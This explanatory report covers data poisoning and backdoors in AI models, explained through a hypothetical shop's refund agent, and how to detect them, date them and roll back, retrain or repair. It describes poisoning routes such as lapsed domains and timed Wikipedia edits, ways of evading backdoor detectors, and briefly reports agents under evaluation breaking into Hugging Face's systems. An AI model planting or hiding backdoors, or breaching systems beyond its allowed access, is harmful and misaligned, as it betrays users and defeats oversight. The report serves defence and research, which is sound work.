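For its agent, the shop should probably test both the old container and a rebuilt one, but put only the rebuilt one into production. Staff first run the 200 refund tests on the old container in isolation to check that the parts match. They then rebuild the container with corrected libraries and run the tests again. If the score drops from about 188 to 170, the new libraries are the likely cause, and staff can update them one at a time to find out which. The rebuilt image normally has a new digest, so the old manifest doesn't cover it and the shop needs a new attestation and a new manifest entry.

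### What Hugging Face could tell its users in July 2026

When a site that hosts other people's models is broken into, anyone who has downloaded from it needs to know whether the files are genuine. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported an intrusion into part of the company's production systems. The company had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site), and had verified that its container images and published software packages were clean. The intruder had gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The notice attributed the intrusion to AI agents of unknown origin, and OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the incident had happened during an evaluation of its own models.

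Hugging Face later gave a firmer account, which the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The company said that the intruder accessed no customer content except five datasets, apparently connected with cybersecurity tests, and that no other public models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected.

In the first notice, the company made a stronger claim about its own software than about its users' models. A plausible reason is that it can compare its own packages with its build records, but often has no independent record of what a user's model file should contain. It hosts millions of models, and their owners may change them at any time. The company didn't explain in the notice how it checked either group.

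Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. It didn't ask them to check their models, but the account review could help reveal tampering, because someone with a stolen token that permits uploads could publish an altered model in the owner's name. Users who had recorded hashes before the intrusion could also check the hosted files against them without relying on the company's investigation, which isn't possible with only a model's name and download link.

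### Poisoned models with valid signatures

Suppose an attacker poisons the shop's conversations on 1 March, and the shop finishes training a new model on them on 5 April. The training software immediately hashes the weights, saves them as safetensors and signs them with a valid certificate. The container is built from the right source code and has an attestation. After a restore, every hash matches, the signature is from the right team and the scanner finds no harmful code. The model still contains the attacker's backdoor, because the poisoned conversations changed the weights before the software hashed them.

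Signing a model or dataset helps against poisoning only if the poisoning happens after the signature. Red Hat lists help against poisoning among the benefits of signing, while Sigstore more carefully claims only that users can check that nobody has tampered with a model after training. The assurances that the NSA and its partners want buyers to request have a similar limit, because a provider can't rule out poisoning that nobody has discovered.

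If the shop's agent misbehaves but its weights still match what the team signed at the end of training, nobody altered them afterwards. Staff can then look for the cause in the training data, the training code or the other parts of the system.

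## Finding the last clean version after data poisoning

When the shop's agent misbehaves although its weights still match the signed hash, staff have to work back through the saved versions to find an unpoisoned one. The difficulty depends largely on how the poison got in, because only some routes leave a reliable record of when it happened.

### How poison gets into training data

Many public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the pages or images separately. Whoever controls a page can change it after the dataset's publisher has checked it, and an attacker can gain control by buying the page's domain name if it has lapsed. Two companies that downloaded the same dataset a year apart may therefore hold different data under the same name.

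Other datasets are snapshots of a site that anyone can edit. Wikipedia releases snapshots on a regular schedule, so an attacker can insert text shortly before one. Volunteers may remove the text within the hour, but it stays in the snapshot. An investigator who visits the page months later sees nothing wrong and has to check the edit history around the time of the snapshot. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) cites an estimate that attackers could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a large public training dataset.

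An attacker can poison a page without editing it if the page has a comment section. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes public discussion pages as a way to put poison on many websites at once. Developers filter web pages heavily before training, so the paper also introduces a method for estimating how much poison would remain.

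*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) warns that people with legitimate access can poison datasets or insert triggers more easily than outsiders. The report covers a research programme on backdoors run by IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency, with NIST among the testers. In the log, an insider's change looks like any other authorised change. Contractors who write training examples could also poison the data, although Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the practicality of this route less.

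Attackers can also poison a model through user ratings. Many developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and then adjust the main model to score well with it. Reese and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had poisoned by reversing some of these preferences. The model declined a request for help with a bank robbery but agreed enthusiastically when one made-up word was added to the request. Poisoned ratings are difficult to date because an attacker can submit a few a day for months.

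(Poisoned documents in the retrieval store don't change the weights, so removing them is a different job.)

### The dates of entry, training and discovery

Suppose the shop adds posts from a public customer forum to its training conversations, and the following happens.

| Date | Event | What is suspect from then on |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | An attacker posts poisoned examples on the forum | Nothing at the shop yet |
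| 1 March | The shop copies the posts into its conversations table | The training data |
| 5 April | A training run on that data finishes, and the new model goes live | The weights |
| 15 May | An employee notices that the agent grants any refund to customers who write a certain phrase | |

The shop's last clean training data is from the night before 1 March, but its last clean weights are from the night of 4 April, because the agent used the February model until 5 April. Restoring everything from 4 April would give staff a clean model but poisoned data, and the next training run would bring back the backdoor.

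Staff need to know when each model's training run read its data, because the finishing date can make a clean model look poisoned or a poisoned one look clean. A run that finished on 5 April may have used a copy of the table made on 20 February, in which case it is free of these posts. A run that reads new data as it arrives can take in poisoned data even on its last day.

### How few documents are enough

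Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this by training 72 models from scratch.

The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They wanted the models to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

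The researchers measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of the output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is higher when text is less predictable, and an increase of 50 already meant noticeably worse writing. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 for every model size by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

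The shop's own training is closer to another of their experiments, in which they fine-tuned an existing model with 8 billion parameters. The trigger made the model comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered most, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect. The shop therefore can't count on a large archive of genuine conversations to dilute a few hundred forged ones.

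The main result covers a very simple behaviour. Anthropic says in its own account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that developers normally add after pretraining. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a 2026 paper on attacks against agents, says the study makes poisoning of the data supply more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

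*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) notes that the earlier experiments tested only what chatbots write, and examines whether pretraining poison can make a deployed agent take a harmful action. It also cites research on attacks whose trigger never appears explicitly in the training data, so searching the data for the trigger phrase would find nothing.

In Anthropic's charts of training runs with 250 poisoned documents, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models showed no sign of the backdoor for roughly the first half of training. They began to produce gibberish only after training on about 100 to 125 of the poisoned documents. A checkpoint saved 40% of the way through would have trained on about 100 of them and could still pass a test that used the correct trigger. If a team resumed training from it on the same data, the backdoor would appear a few days later. A checkpoint is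 therefore clean only if it dates from before the run reached the first poisoned document, which may be long before the first bad output.

### Comparing versions of the training data

If staff know the trigger phrase, they can search for it in the locked copies of the conversations table. In the example, the copy from 28 February doesn't contain the phrase and the copy from 2 March does. The table's log shows which import job added the records, and the provenance record gives the forum's address and the time of the download.

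Staff then need to examine everything else from the same source, import job or user accounts. An attacker who planted one trigger may have planted another, and the first poisoned record staff find may not be the first that arrived.

Without a known phrase, they have to compare whole versions, and it helps to separate changed records from new ones. A customer conversation from last year should not change, so any old record whose hash differs between the February and May copies is worth checking. Apart from corrections and erasures that the shop has logged, that list is usually short. New records are a much bigger problem. If the shop adds 2,000 conversations a day, it will have collected 150,000 in the 75 days before discovery. Nobody can read them all carefully, but staff can group them by source and start with sources that are new, unusually active or open to anyone.

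The comparison can't always identify the last clean version. If the poison was already on a page when the shop first downloaded it, every copy contains the same text and no difference appears. An insider with access to the provenance records may have falsified them. The dates in those records are usually download dates, which may be later than the date a page was poisoned. For a dataset made of web links, the shop may have to download the items again and compare them with its stored hashes, but a mismatch doesn't show which version was genuine.

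### Tracing a bad answer to the examples behind it

A more technical method traces the misbehaviour back to the training examples that caused it. Shan and colleagues developed an early version in *Poison Forensics* (2022). Their program groups the training examples by how they affect the model's parameters, then removes each group's influence from the model in turn. If the wrong answer doesn't depend on a group, the program discards that group, splits the rest and repeats the process until mostly poison remains. They reported that in tests on image and malware classifiers, the program found more than 96% of the poison, with few false alarms.

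*Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that can start from a single wrong output. It uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular prediction. Apart from its sign, the estimate is *g*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*t*, where *g* is the gradient for the wrong output (how its error changes as each weight changes), *t* is the same gradient for one training example, and *H* describes how sharply the error curves. The estimate is large when learning the training example moved the weights in a direction that also affected the wrong output.

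On its own, this estimate picks out too many innocent examples. The improved method has four steps.

1. Compute the influence of every training image on the one that the model got wrong.
2. Give the wrongly classified image a random label, blur or rotate it, and compute the influences again. Repeat this with many different alterations.
3. Flag training images whose influence drops sharply under nearly all the alterations. The influence of poisoned images tends to collapse, while that of clean images changes without a clear pattern.
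4. Retrain the model without the flagged images.

Li and colleagues tested this method on a small image classifier, using three kinds of attack and two datasets of 50,000 training images. After retraining, the attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in all six combinations of attack and dataset, compared with three for the next best methods. However, the accuracy of the flags varied widely. The method flagged between 19% and 100% of the poisoned images, and only 2% to 37% of the images it flagged were poisoned.

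Low precision is tolerable for retraining, since the model can be trained without a few thousand clean images. But it makes an attack harder to date, because the oldest flagged example is probably clean. Suppose a similar method flags 1,000 of the shop's conversations and 13% of them are poisoned. If the 870 clean ones are spread evenly over a year, there are two or three a day. If the 130 poisoned ones arrived over three days, each of those days has about 46 flagged conversations. Staff should therefore look for a cluster of arrival dates, although an attacker who spread the poison over the whole year would leave no cluster.

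Having more known bad outputs also helps. In a test on larger images, precision rose from 49% with one bad output to 67% with five, so the shop should save every refund conversation that went wrong. A suspicious training example is a less reliable starting point. When Li and colleagues started from a known poisoned training image in one test, retraining failed to remove the attack at all.

The experiments didn't include language models. The calculation requires a gradient for every training example, which takes far more computation for a model with billions of parameters. The shop would also need the exact weights and the complete training data from its backups.

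### How well detectors find backdoors

Staff can also test the saved models. If they know the trigger phrase, they can do this quickly by typing it into each version and seeing whether the agent grants the refund. Even if the backdoor works only 30% of the time, ten independent attempts would miss it only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰).

If the people restoring a model know nothing about the trigger, they need a detector, and detectors have had mixed results. The TrojAI teams settled on two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights without running it, which is fast but works less well on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would switch on hidden behaviour. It takes much more computing power, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the more successful approach.

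In the programme's 2024 test on language models, the best detectors from four teams reached a ROC-AUC of 1.0. This is the probability that a detector gives a random poisoned model a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. But every backdoor in that test worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators ran the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied greatly, and the worst was about 0.5. In an earlier test on question-answering models, results dropped only slightly with weaker backdoors, so such backdoors don't always defeat detectors.

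False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. Clean models can learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that detectors can flag as backdoors. Detectors also tended to overfit to the models they were developed on and were very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. Reese and colleagues list models above seven billion parameters and AI agents among the areas the programme covered only partly or not at all. In their summary, they call language models an unsolved security challenge, which seems a fairer guide for the shop than the perfect scores.

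Microsoft (2026) published a newer scanner in February 2026 that relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner first prompts the model with chat formatting markers, which can make the model reproduce parts of those examples. It then picks out suspicious phrases and checks whether each one draws an unusual share of the model's attention and makes its output unusually predictable. Finally, it produces a ranked list of possible triggers. The scanner doesn't need to recover the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor.

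Microsoft tested models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports a low false-alarm rate. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that Microsoft detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. That is a miss rate of about 12%. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%.

The scanner needs access to the model's weights and works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It can work poorly when the trigger is a subject or a tone instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's underlying idea on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the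 fourth book, and it wouldn't have activated the backdoor.

Two papers from November 2026 describe ways to find traces of fine-tuning in a model's weights. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compare a suspect model with the base model it came from. This suits a company with good backups, which should have both models. Their best method turns the differences in weights into ranked lists of words. In 11 of 12 settings, a word that named the backdoor was among the first ten. This score measures how useful the list is, but somebody still has to recognise the relevant word without knowing it in advance.

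They also tried to evade the methods. Training the backdoored model to behave like the base model on ordinary text hid the backdoor from methods that compare outputs or internal activity. Rearranging the model's internal units hid it from methods that compare weights. None of the methods withstood both. The trigger phrase also ranked just as highly for a control model that had seen it in harmless training examples, so a candidate phrase isn't confirmed as a trigger until someone tries it on the model.

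*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that examines only the suspect model's weights and often ranks part of the trigger as its top candidate. An attacker who knows the method can avoid training the layers it examines and then disguise those layers. This reduced the method's success to 0 of 16 models. In the eight models where the disguise was random noise, the backdoor still worked every time.

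### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors won't find every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some are undetectable in practice if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

Their first construction works for any classifier. The attacker makes the model check each input for a hidden digital signature that only the attacker can produce. Someone who can query the model but not inspect it has no efficient way to find an input on which it differs from the clean version. This result assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which nobody has proved, but much of online banking depends on the same assumption.

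The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who can read all the weights and the training data. It depends on the assumption that a problem from lattice-based cryptography is hard, and it applies to one fairly simple training method that uses random features. The dishonest trainer replaces the random numbers with ones that contain the backdoor, and no efficient test can distinguish them from truly random ones.

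In both proofs, the attacker trains the model or fully controls it. They don't show that someone who slips a few hundred posts into a dataset can achieve the same, and the second doesn't cover today's language models. The shop should therefore worry about this result mainly when it buys a model from a company it can't trust. For a model it trained with its own software, poor detectors are the more immediate problem.

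### Searching 64 saved versions

Suppose the shop has 64 saved versions of its model, numbered from oldest to newest, and knows that the newest is poisoned. Testing all of them with a detector that takes four hours per version would take more than ten days. If every version after the first poisoned one is also poisoned, staff can start with version 32 instead. If it is poisoned, the first poisoned version is somewhere from 1 to 32, and if it is clean, somewhere from 33 to 64. Each further test halves the remaining range, so six tests are enough, because 2⁶ = 64.

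This works well with a perfect detector. If each test instead has an independent 20% chance of missing poison and never raises a false alarm, the chance of a correct result depends on how many of the six versions tested are poisoned.

| First poisoned version | Versions tested | Poisoned among them | Correct with one test each | Correct with three tests each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 | 6 | 26% | 95% |
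| 33 | 32, 48, 40, 36, 34, 33 | 5 | 33% | 96% |
| 49 | 32, 48, 56, 52, 50, 49 | 4 | 41% | 97% |
| 64 | 32, 48, 56, 60, 62, 63 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

In the first row, the whole archive is poisoned, and staff discover this only if all six tests detect the poison, which has a probability of 0.8⁶, or 26%. In the other 74% of cases, they identify a poisoned version as the last clean one. An early mistake is the most harmful. If the test of version 32 misses the poison, the search moves to versions 33 to 64 and never returns to the earlier ones.

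Repeating each test three times, and treating a version as poisoned if any of the three detects poison, cuts the miss rate to 0.2³, or 0.8%. The search then takes 18 tests and succeeds with a probability of 0.992⁶, or about 95%. False alarms also become more common. If a single test wrongly flags 5% of clean versions, three will flag about 14%. A false alarm sends the search too far back, which loses good work but doesn't restore the poison.

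The 95% applies only if the repeats are independent, and three runs of the same detector usually aren't. If the detector misses 20% of backdoors because it can't detect their type, it will miss a backdoor of that type in every run and version. Eighteen clean results are then no stronger evidence than one. Three detectors that work differently are better, though they may still share a weakness, such as a reliance on fixed trigger phrases.

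To test its detectors, the shop should first run each one on the April model, which it knows is poisoned. If a detector finds nothing there, staff should ignore its clean results for older versions.

The assumption that poison stays once it arrives can also be wrong. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. A later version may therefore test clean while an earlier one tests poisoned, and a binary search can pick the later one. Models that the shop trained separately on different selections of data don't form a sequence. In both situations, the shop should test every version it might restore. After any search, it is also worth testing a few versions older than the one the search picked.

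### What justifies calling a version known-good

The strongest evidence that a model is clean is a date that doesn't depend on detecting the poison. If reliable records show that the model's training run read its last item before the first poisoned item arrived, that poison isn't in the model, however well the attacker hid it. The same must be true of the model that training started from. Staff should choose a version from some time before the earliest poisoned record they have found, since there may be an earlier one.

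Behavioural tests can then support the date. Suppose a version has a 50% chance of being poisoned, based on the records, and a detector that misses 20% of poisoned models and never raises a false alarm finds nothing. The chance that it is poisoned falls to 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or about one in six, which is still too high for an agent that can pay out money. If the records had already reduced the chance to 2%, the same clean result would lower it to about one in 250.

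For the February model, the shop might add these lines to the manifest:

```
version:          support-model-7
status:           known-good for the forum incident of 1 March 2026
last data read:   12 Feb 2026
starting model:   sha256 5e0d...77ab, downloaded 3 Nov 2025
provenance:       import log checked against locked copies
known trigger:    0 of 100 attempts (April model: 97 of 100)
detectors:        2 run, both flag the April model, neither flags this one
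refund test v5:   188 of 200 correct
not tested:       triggers based on meaning
```

Each line of evidence covers a weakness in the others, and the detectors' results would mean little if they hadn't flagged the April model. A version that passes every test but has no record of its training data doesn't meet the standard. Staff may still have to use it if nothing better exists, but they should label it as unconfirmed and require a staff member to approve any refund the agent issues.

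Known-good status applies only to a named incident, because nobody can show that a model is free of every possible backdoor. The status is also provisional. Anthropic notes that defenders have some advantage against poisoning, because the attacker has to choose the poison before the defenders inspect the data and the model. A company that keeps its old versions can examine them again when a better scanner appears. If the shop's investigators later find a poisoned post that the shop collected on 5 February, the February model loses its known-good status, and so does every other version whose training run read data after that date.

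## Rolling back, retraining or repairing a poisoned model

Once the shop has identified its February model as a known-good version, it can put that model back into service the same day. This stops the bad refunds but loses whatever the April model learned from the genuine conversations added since February. The table lists the ways to get a clean model, roughly from least to most expensive.

| Option | When it applies | What it costs |
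|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier released model | A known-good release exists and works with the current software | Whatever later models learned |
| Resume from a checkpoint saved before the poison and replay the rest with clean data | The poison entered late in the run, and staff know when | The computing time from that point to the end |
| Repair the current weights | There is no clean starting point, or staff need a stopgap | Usually less computing time, but often some accuracy and a lot of testing |
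| Retrain from the start | The poison entered early or all through the run | The whole run again |

Returning to an earlier release mostly means loading its files, along with its tokenizer, configuration and prompts. The February model may not be able to use a tool that the shop introduced in March, such as one that issues vouchers. It will still quote current prices, because those come from the retrieval store. If it passes the 200 refund tests, the shop may decide to keep it until the next planned training run instead of paying for a more expensive fix.

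### Replaying a run from a checkpoint

Training software adjusts a model's weights after each batch, a small group of examples. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. To roll back a run, an engineer loads the last checkpoint saved before the poisoned data entered training, removes the poisoned examples and repeats the training from there. The number of weight updates to repeat is the number of epochs replayed multiplied by the number of batches per epoch.

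In *Physics-Aware Machine Unlearning for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Haider, Nadeem and Rahman (2026) tried this on small neural networks that control electric car chargers and solar inverters in a simulated power grid. The simulated attacker replaced the correct answers in the training data from epoch 900 to epoch 949, so that the charging controller always drew the maximum load. The researchers then stopped training. Replaying those 50 epochs required 1,250 batches and took two seconds for the charging controller, while full retraining required 3,000 epochs, or 75,000 batches.

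That saving depends on stopping the run as soon as the attack ends. If the run had continued to epoch 3,000 before anyone noticed the attack, weights saved after epoch 900 would have been suspect, and the replay from epoch 900 would have taken 2,100 × 25 = 52,500 batches.

In tests by Haider and colleagues, restored controllers broke physical limits in 2.8% of cases, compared with 0.8% for controllers that had never been poisoned. The restored controllers may have done worse because they had much less training. In a separate breakdown for the charging controller, the two rates were almost the same, at 6.9% and 6.8%. The paper describes the restored weights as equivalent to those of a run without the attack, despite the overall difference.

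For a replay to give exactly the model that a clean run would have given, several conditions have to hold.

- The checkpoint dates from before the first poisoned batch, and nobody has altered it since.
- It is a complete training checkpoint, not just a copy of the weights.
- The replay uses the same settings and the same clean data in the same order. Deleting 250 documents moves every later document forward and changes all the batches after it, so an engineer who wants an exact comparison has to put clean documents of equal length in their place.
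- Nobody used the poisoned data for earlier decisions, such as building the tokenizer or choosing the learning rate.
- The software gives the same result every time it runs.

The last condition rarely holds for large models. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, therefore require only that the new model be one that training without the removed data could plausibly have produced. Two clean training runs would also produce different weights, so a mismatch in the weights doesn't indicate that poison remains.

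### Two versions of a 100-day run

Suppose a developer trains a model for 100 days on 1,000 processors at €2 an hour each, which comes to €48,000 a day and €4.8 million in all. The run makes a single pass through its data.

In one version, the poison is in a collection of forum posts that the developer added after day 60, so a checkpoint from the end of day 60 is clean. The developer replays 40 days for €1.92 million and saves €2.88 million. If the nearest clean checkpoint is a day older, the replay costs €48,000 more.

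In the other version, the developer shuffles all the data before the run, and it contains 250 poisoned documents, the number that was enough in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. These documents divide the run into 251 stretches with the same average length, so the first poisoned document is expected after 100/251 days, or about 0.4 days. A checkpoint from just before then would save less than ten hours of training, worth about €19,000. The checkpoint from the end of the first day has only an 8% chance of being clean (0.99²⁵⁰), and later ones are even less likely to be clean, so the developer has to start again.

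Fewer poisoned documents would leave more of the run usable. The expected wait for the first of *n* such documents is 100/(*n* + 1) days, so the first of nine would arrive after ten days on average, and a single one after 50. Repeated passes through the same data leave less of the run usable. If the 100 days consist of ten passes, the model has read every document by day ten, whatever their order.

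Developers can prepare for this by shuffling data within blocks instead of across the whole dataset, and by leaving the sources they trust least until late in the run. The extra checkpoints recommended earlier, taken before each new source, then save much more work. However, the order of the data affects what the model learns, and poison that arrives near the end has little clean training after it to weaken it.

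### Training separate models on separate shards

Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which limits how much work a deletion causes.

1. The developer divides the training data into shards, with each record in only one of them.
2. A separate model trains on each shard and never sees the others.
3. Within a shard, the data enters in slices. The software saves the model's state before each new slice.
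4. To answer a question, all the models respond, and the software combines their answers, for instance by majority vote.
5. To delete a record, the developer goes back to the state saved before its slice and retrains that one model from there.

With 20 shards of 50 slices each, this made deletion 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for eight requests on shopping records, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 requests on pictures of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, deletion was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and the share of photographs with the right label among the model's top five answers fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced that loss to about two points.

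The method was designed for customers who want their data removed, and Bourtoule and colleagues leave poisoning out of scope. Whether it helps against poisoning depends on how many shards contain poisoned records. If *k* poisoned records are assigned at random to *S* shards, they end up in *S*(1 − (1 − 1/*S*)ᵏ) shards on average.

| Poisoned records | Shards affected, out of 20 | Shards that need no retraining |
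|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 95% |
| 8 | 6.7 | 66% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 5% |
| 250 | 20 | None |

This fits the finding that sharding stops saving time at about three requests per shard. With 250 scattered documents, every shard is poisoned and the developer must retrain all 20 models. But if the developer assigns whole sources to shards and the poison came from one forum, only one shard is poisoned and the developer can keep 95% of the work. Before anyone discovers the attack, the other 19 models can also outvote the poisoned one.

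The company has to adopt this design before training, since it can't divide an existing model into shards. The design is also hard to apply to a model like the shop's. Twenty models cost more to run than one, each has learned from a twentieth of the data, and there is no obvious way to take a majority vote on a paragraph of text. Saving states between slices is more practical and also works for a single model. It amounts to the advice above about blocks.

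### Recovering a model that many participants trained together

In federated learning, participants such as phones or hospitals train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends out the current model, each participant computes an update from its own records, and the server combines the updates. A malicious participant can poison the model by sending false updates. Operators often identify the attacker many rounds later without knowing when the attack began, so they can't simply roll back to an earlier model. Repeating the whole training run would use every participant's battery, bandwidth and time again.

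Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, use stored history to avoid most of that work. The server keeps the shared model and every participant's update from every round. After an attack, it removes the malicious participants and starts a new model. It then estimates what each remaining participant would have sent this time, roughly as

*ĝ* = *g* + *H*(*ŵ* − *w*)

Here *g* is the stored update, *w* is the old shared model in that round, *ŵ* is the new one, and *H* describes how the update changes as the weights change. Because errors in these estimates build up, the server requests real updates in the first and last few rounds, at regular intervals in between, and whenever an estimate looks too large.

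In one test with handwritten digits, 40 malicious participants planted a backdoor that worked every time. FedRecover and full retraining both cut the backdoor's success rate to 1%, with a 7% error rate on ordinary digits, and FedRecover saved the participants 88% of the work on average. It also matched full retraining when the detection step had misclassified some participants. Cao and colleagues prove that the recovered model stays close to a retrained one, but their proof relies on assumptions that deep neural networks generally don't meet.

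The server needs extra storage for this history. Each update is as large as the model, so the history's size is roughly the number of rounds × (participants + 1) × the model's size. For 2,000 rounds, 100 participants and a model with a million parameters at 4 bytes each, that is 808 GB. For a model with 7 billion parameters it is nearly 5,700 TB, which would cost about €113,000 a month at the price assumed earlier. Cao and colleagues consider the storage requirement acceptable because servers are powerful, and for small models it is. The history also needs the same locked storage as any other backup, because the method assumes that the attacker never controlled the server.

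Stored updates are also a privacy risk, since someone who holds them may be able to reconstruct parts of the participants' data. *PDLRecover* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by splitting each update into coded shares, which reveal the update only if a set number of participants combine theirs. The method estimates updates in much the same way but needs no central server and can continue if some participants have left. Li, Wu and colleagues report that it produces a model comparable to a retrained one in much less computing time. They also describe a successor to FedRecover that saves memory by storing only selected information.

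### Repairing the weights

Machine unlearning methods try to remove the influence of particular training examples from a trained model. Most adjust the existing weights, for example by continuing to train on the clean data or by training in reverse on the bad examples (gradient ascent).

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight such methods under unusually good conditions. Each method received a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the original training's computing time. The models were an image classifier and a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model, used to judge film reviews. No method consistently matched retraining. The table shows the results for an attack meant to lower the image classifier's overall accuracy, in which 750 of 50,000 images were poisoned.

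| Treatment | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|
| None | 81.7% |
| Continued training on the clean images | 87.7% |
| Continued training of the last layers only | 71.2% |
| Last layers retrained from scratch | 49.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 10%, no better than guessing |
| Full retraining without the poison | 89.2% |

Continued training did well here, but it usually failed against attacks aimed at particular inputs, even when ordinary accuracy stayed high. Other methods that worked on images failed on text. The researchers suggest two reasons. Poisoned examples move the weights much further than ordinary examples do, so a small computing budget may not be enough to bring the weights back. Poisoned examples also move the weights in a direction that training on clean data barely affects. The researchers tested both ideas only on simple models whose best weights can be found exactly.

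If repairing the model from the 100-day run takes 10% of the original computing time, it would cost up to €480,000. Replaying from a checkpoint is cheaper only if the poison entered in the last ten days. The table at the start of this section puts repair after replay because a repaired model needs much more testing and the money spent on repair may be wasted.

Staff rarely have a complete list of the poison. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) put a small white patch on 500 of 50,000 training images and gave those images a false label. They then removed only part of the poison and retrained from scratch. Retraining brought no improvement when they had found less than 80% of the 500 images. Even full retraining can therefore fail if the team deletes only the examples it has recognised. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also notes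 that retraining no longer gives the best possible result when unknown poison remains in the data. The shop should leave out everything it took from the forum, including posts that look harmless, even though it will lose some good examples.

One repair method in the same tests worked when only 10% of the poison had been identified. It finds weights that matter far more for the poisoned examples than for the rest and shrinks them. This suited the white patch, whose effect was concentrated in a few weights, but on the data with the patch it reduced accuracy by almost nine percentage points. It did nothing for a model trained on cat and dog images with swapped labels. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) improved the method and reduced the average accuracy loss in its tests from 5.68% to 1.41%.

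Repair has also worked when a team found the most influential training examples. In the influence experiments on image classifiers described earlier, Li and colleagues compared full retraining with continued training of all layers on the remaining images. Both removed the backdoors and kept accuracy high, but continued training took much less computing. Methods that reversed training steps or shrank weights also removed the attacks but reduced accuracy, because so many of the flagged images were clean.

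The share of poisoned examples that a team must find to stop an attack varies greatly. It was nearly all of them for an attack that spread an invisible pattern over the whole image. For an attack that left the labels correct, removing the 19% of poisoned images that the method had found stopped the attack completely, while removing the other 81% instead left it working every time. The number of examples deleted is therefore poor evidence that a repair has succeeded.

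*MUBox* (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods, found that success depended heavily on the type of attack and its setting, even when all the poisoned data had been identified. One method kept the model accurate with 2,500 poisoned images but not with 5,000.

### Whether further training removes a backdoor

Fine-tuning the April model on new conversations may not remove its backdoor. Souly and colleagues saw one weaken slowly under clean training, but a backdoor that works one time in ten can still pay out refunds. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that an extra tenth of training on clean reviews left GPT-2's backdoor in place. Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that backdoors they had deliberately trained into language models survived standard safety training, and were most persistent in the largest models. Haider and colleagues state that their attack persists through later clean training,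 but they didn't measure this because they stopped the run at the height of the attack.

*Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (2024) reports some better results for image classifiers. Its method first makes the model worse on a few clean images to expose suspicious internal units, then resets those units and trains the model again. This cut the success rate of a patch backdoor from 94% to 8%, but lowered accuracy by seven percentage points. A trigger that differed from image to image still worked 37% of the time. After either of two other methods, a backdoor triggered by blending a second picture into the image still worked more than 94% of the time.

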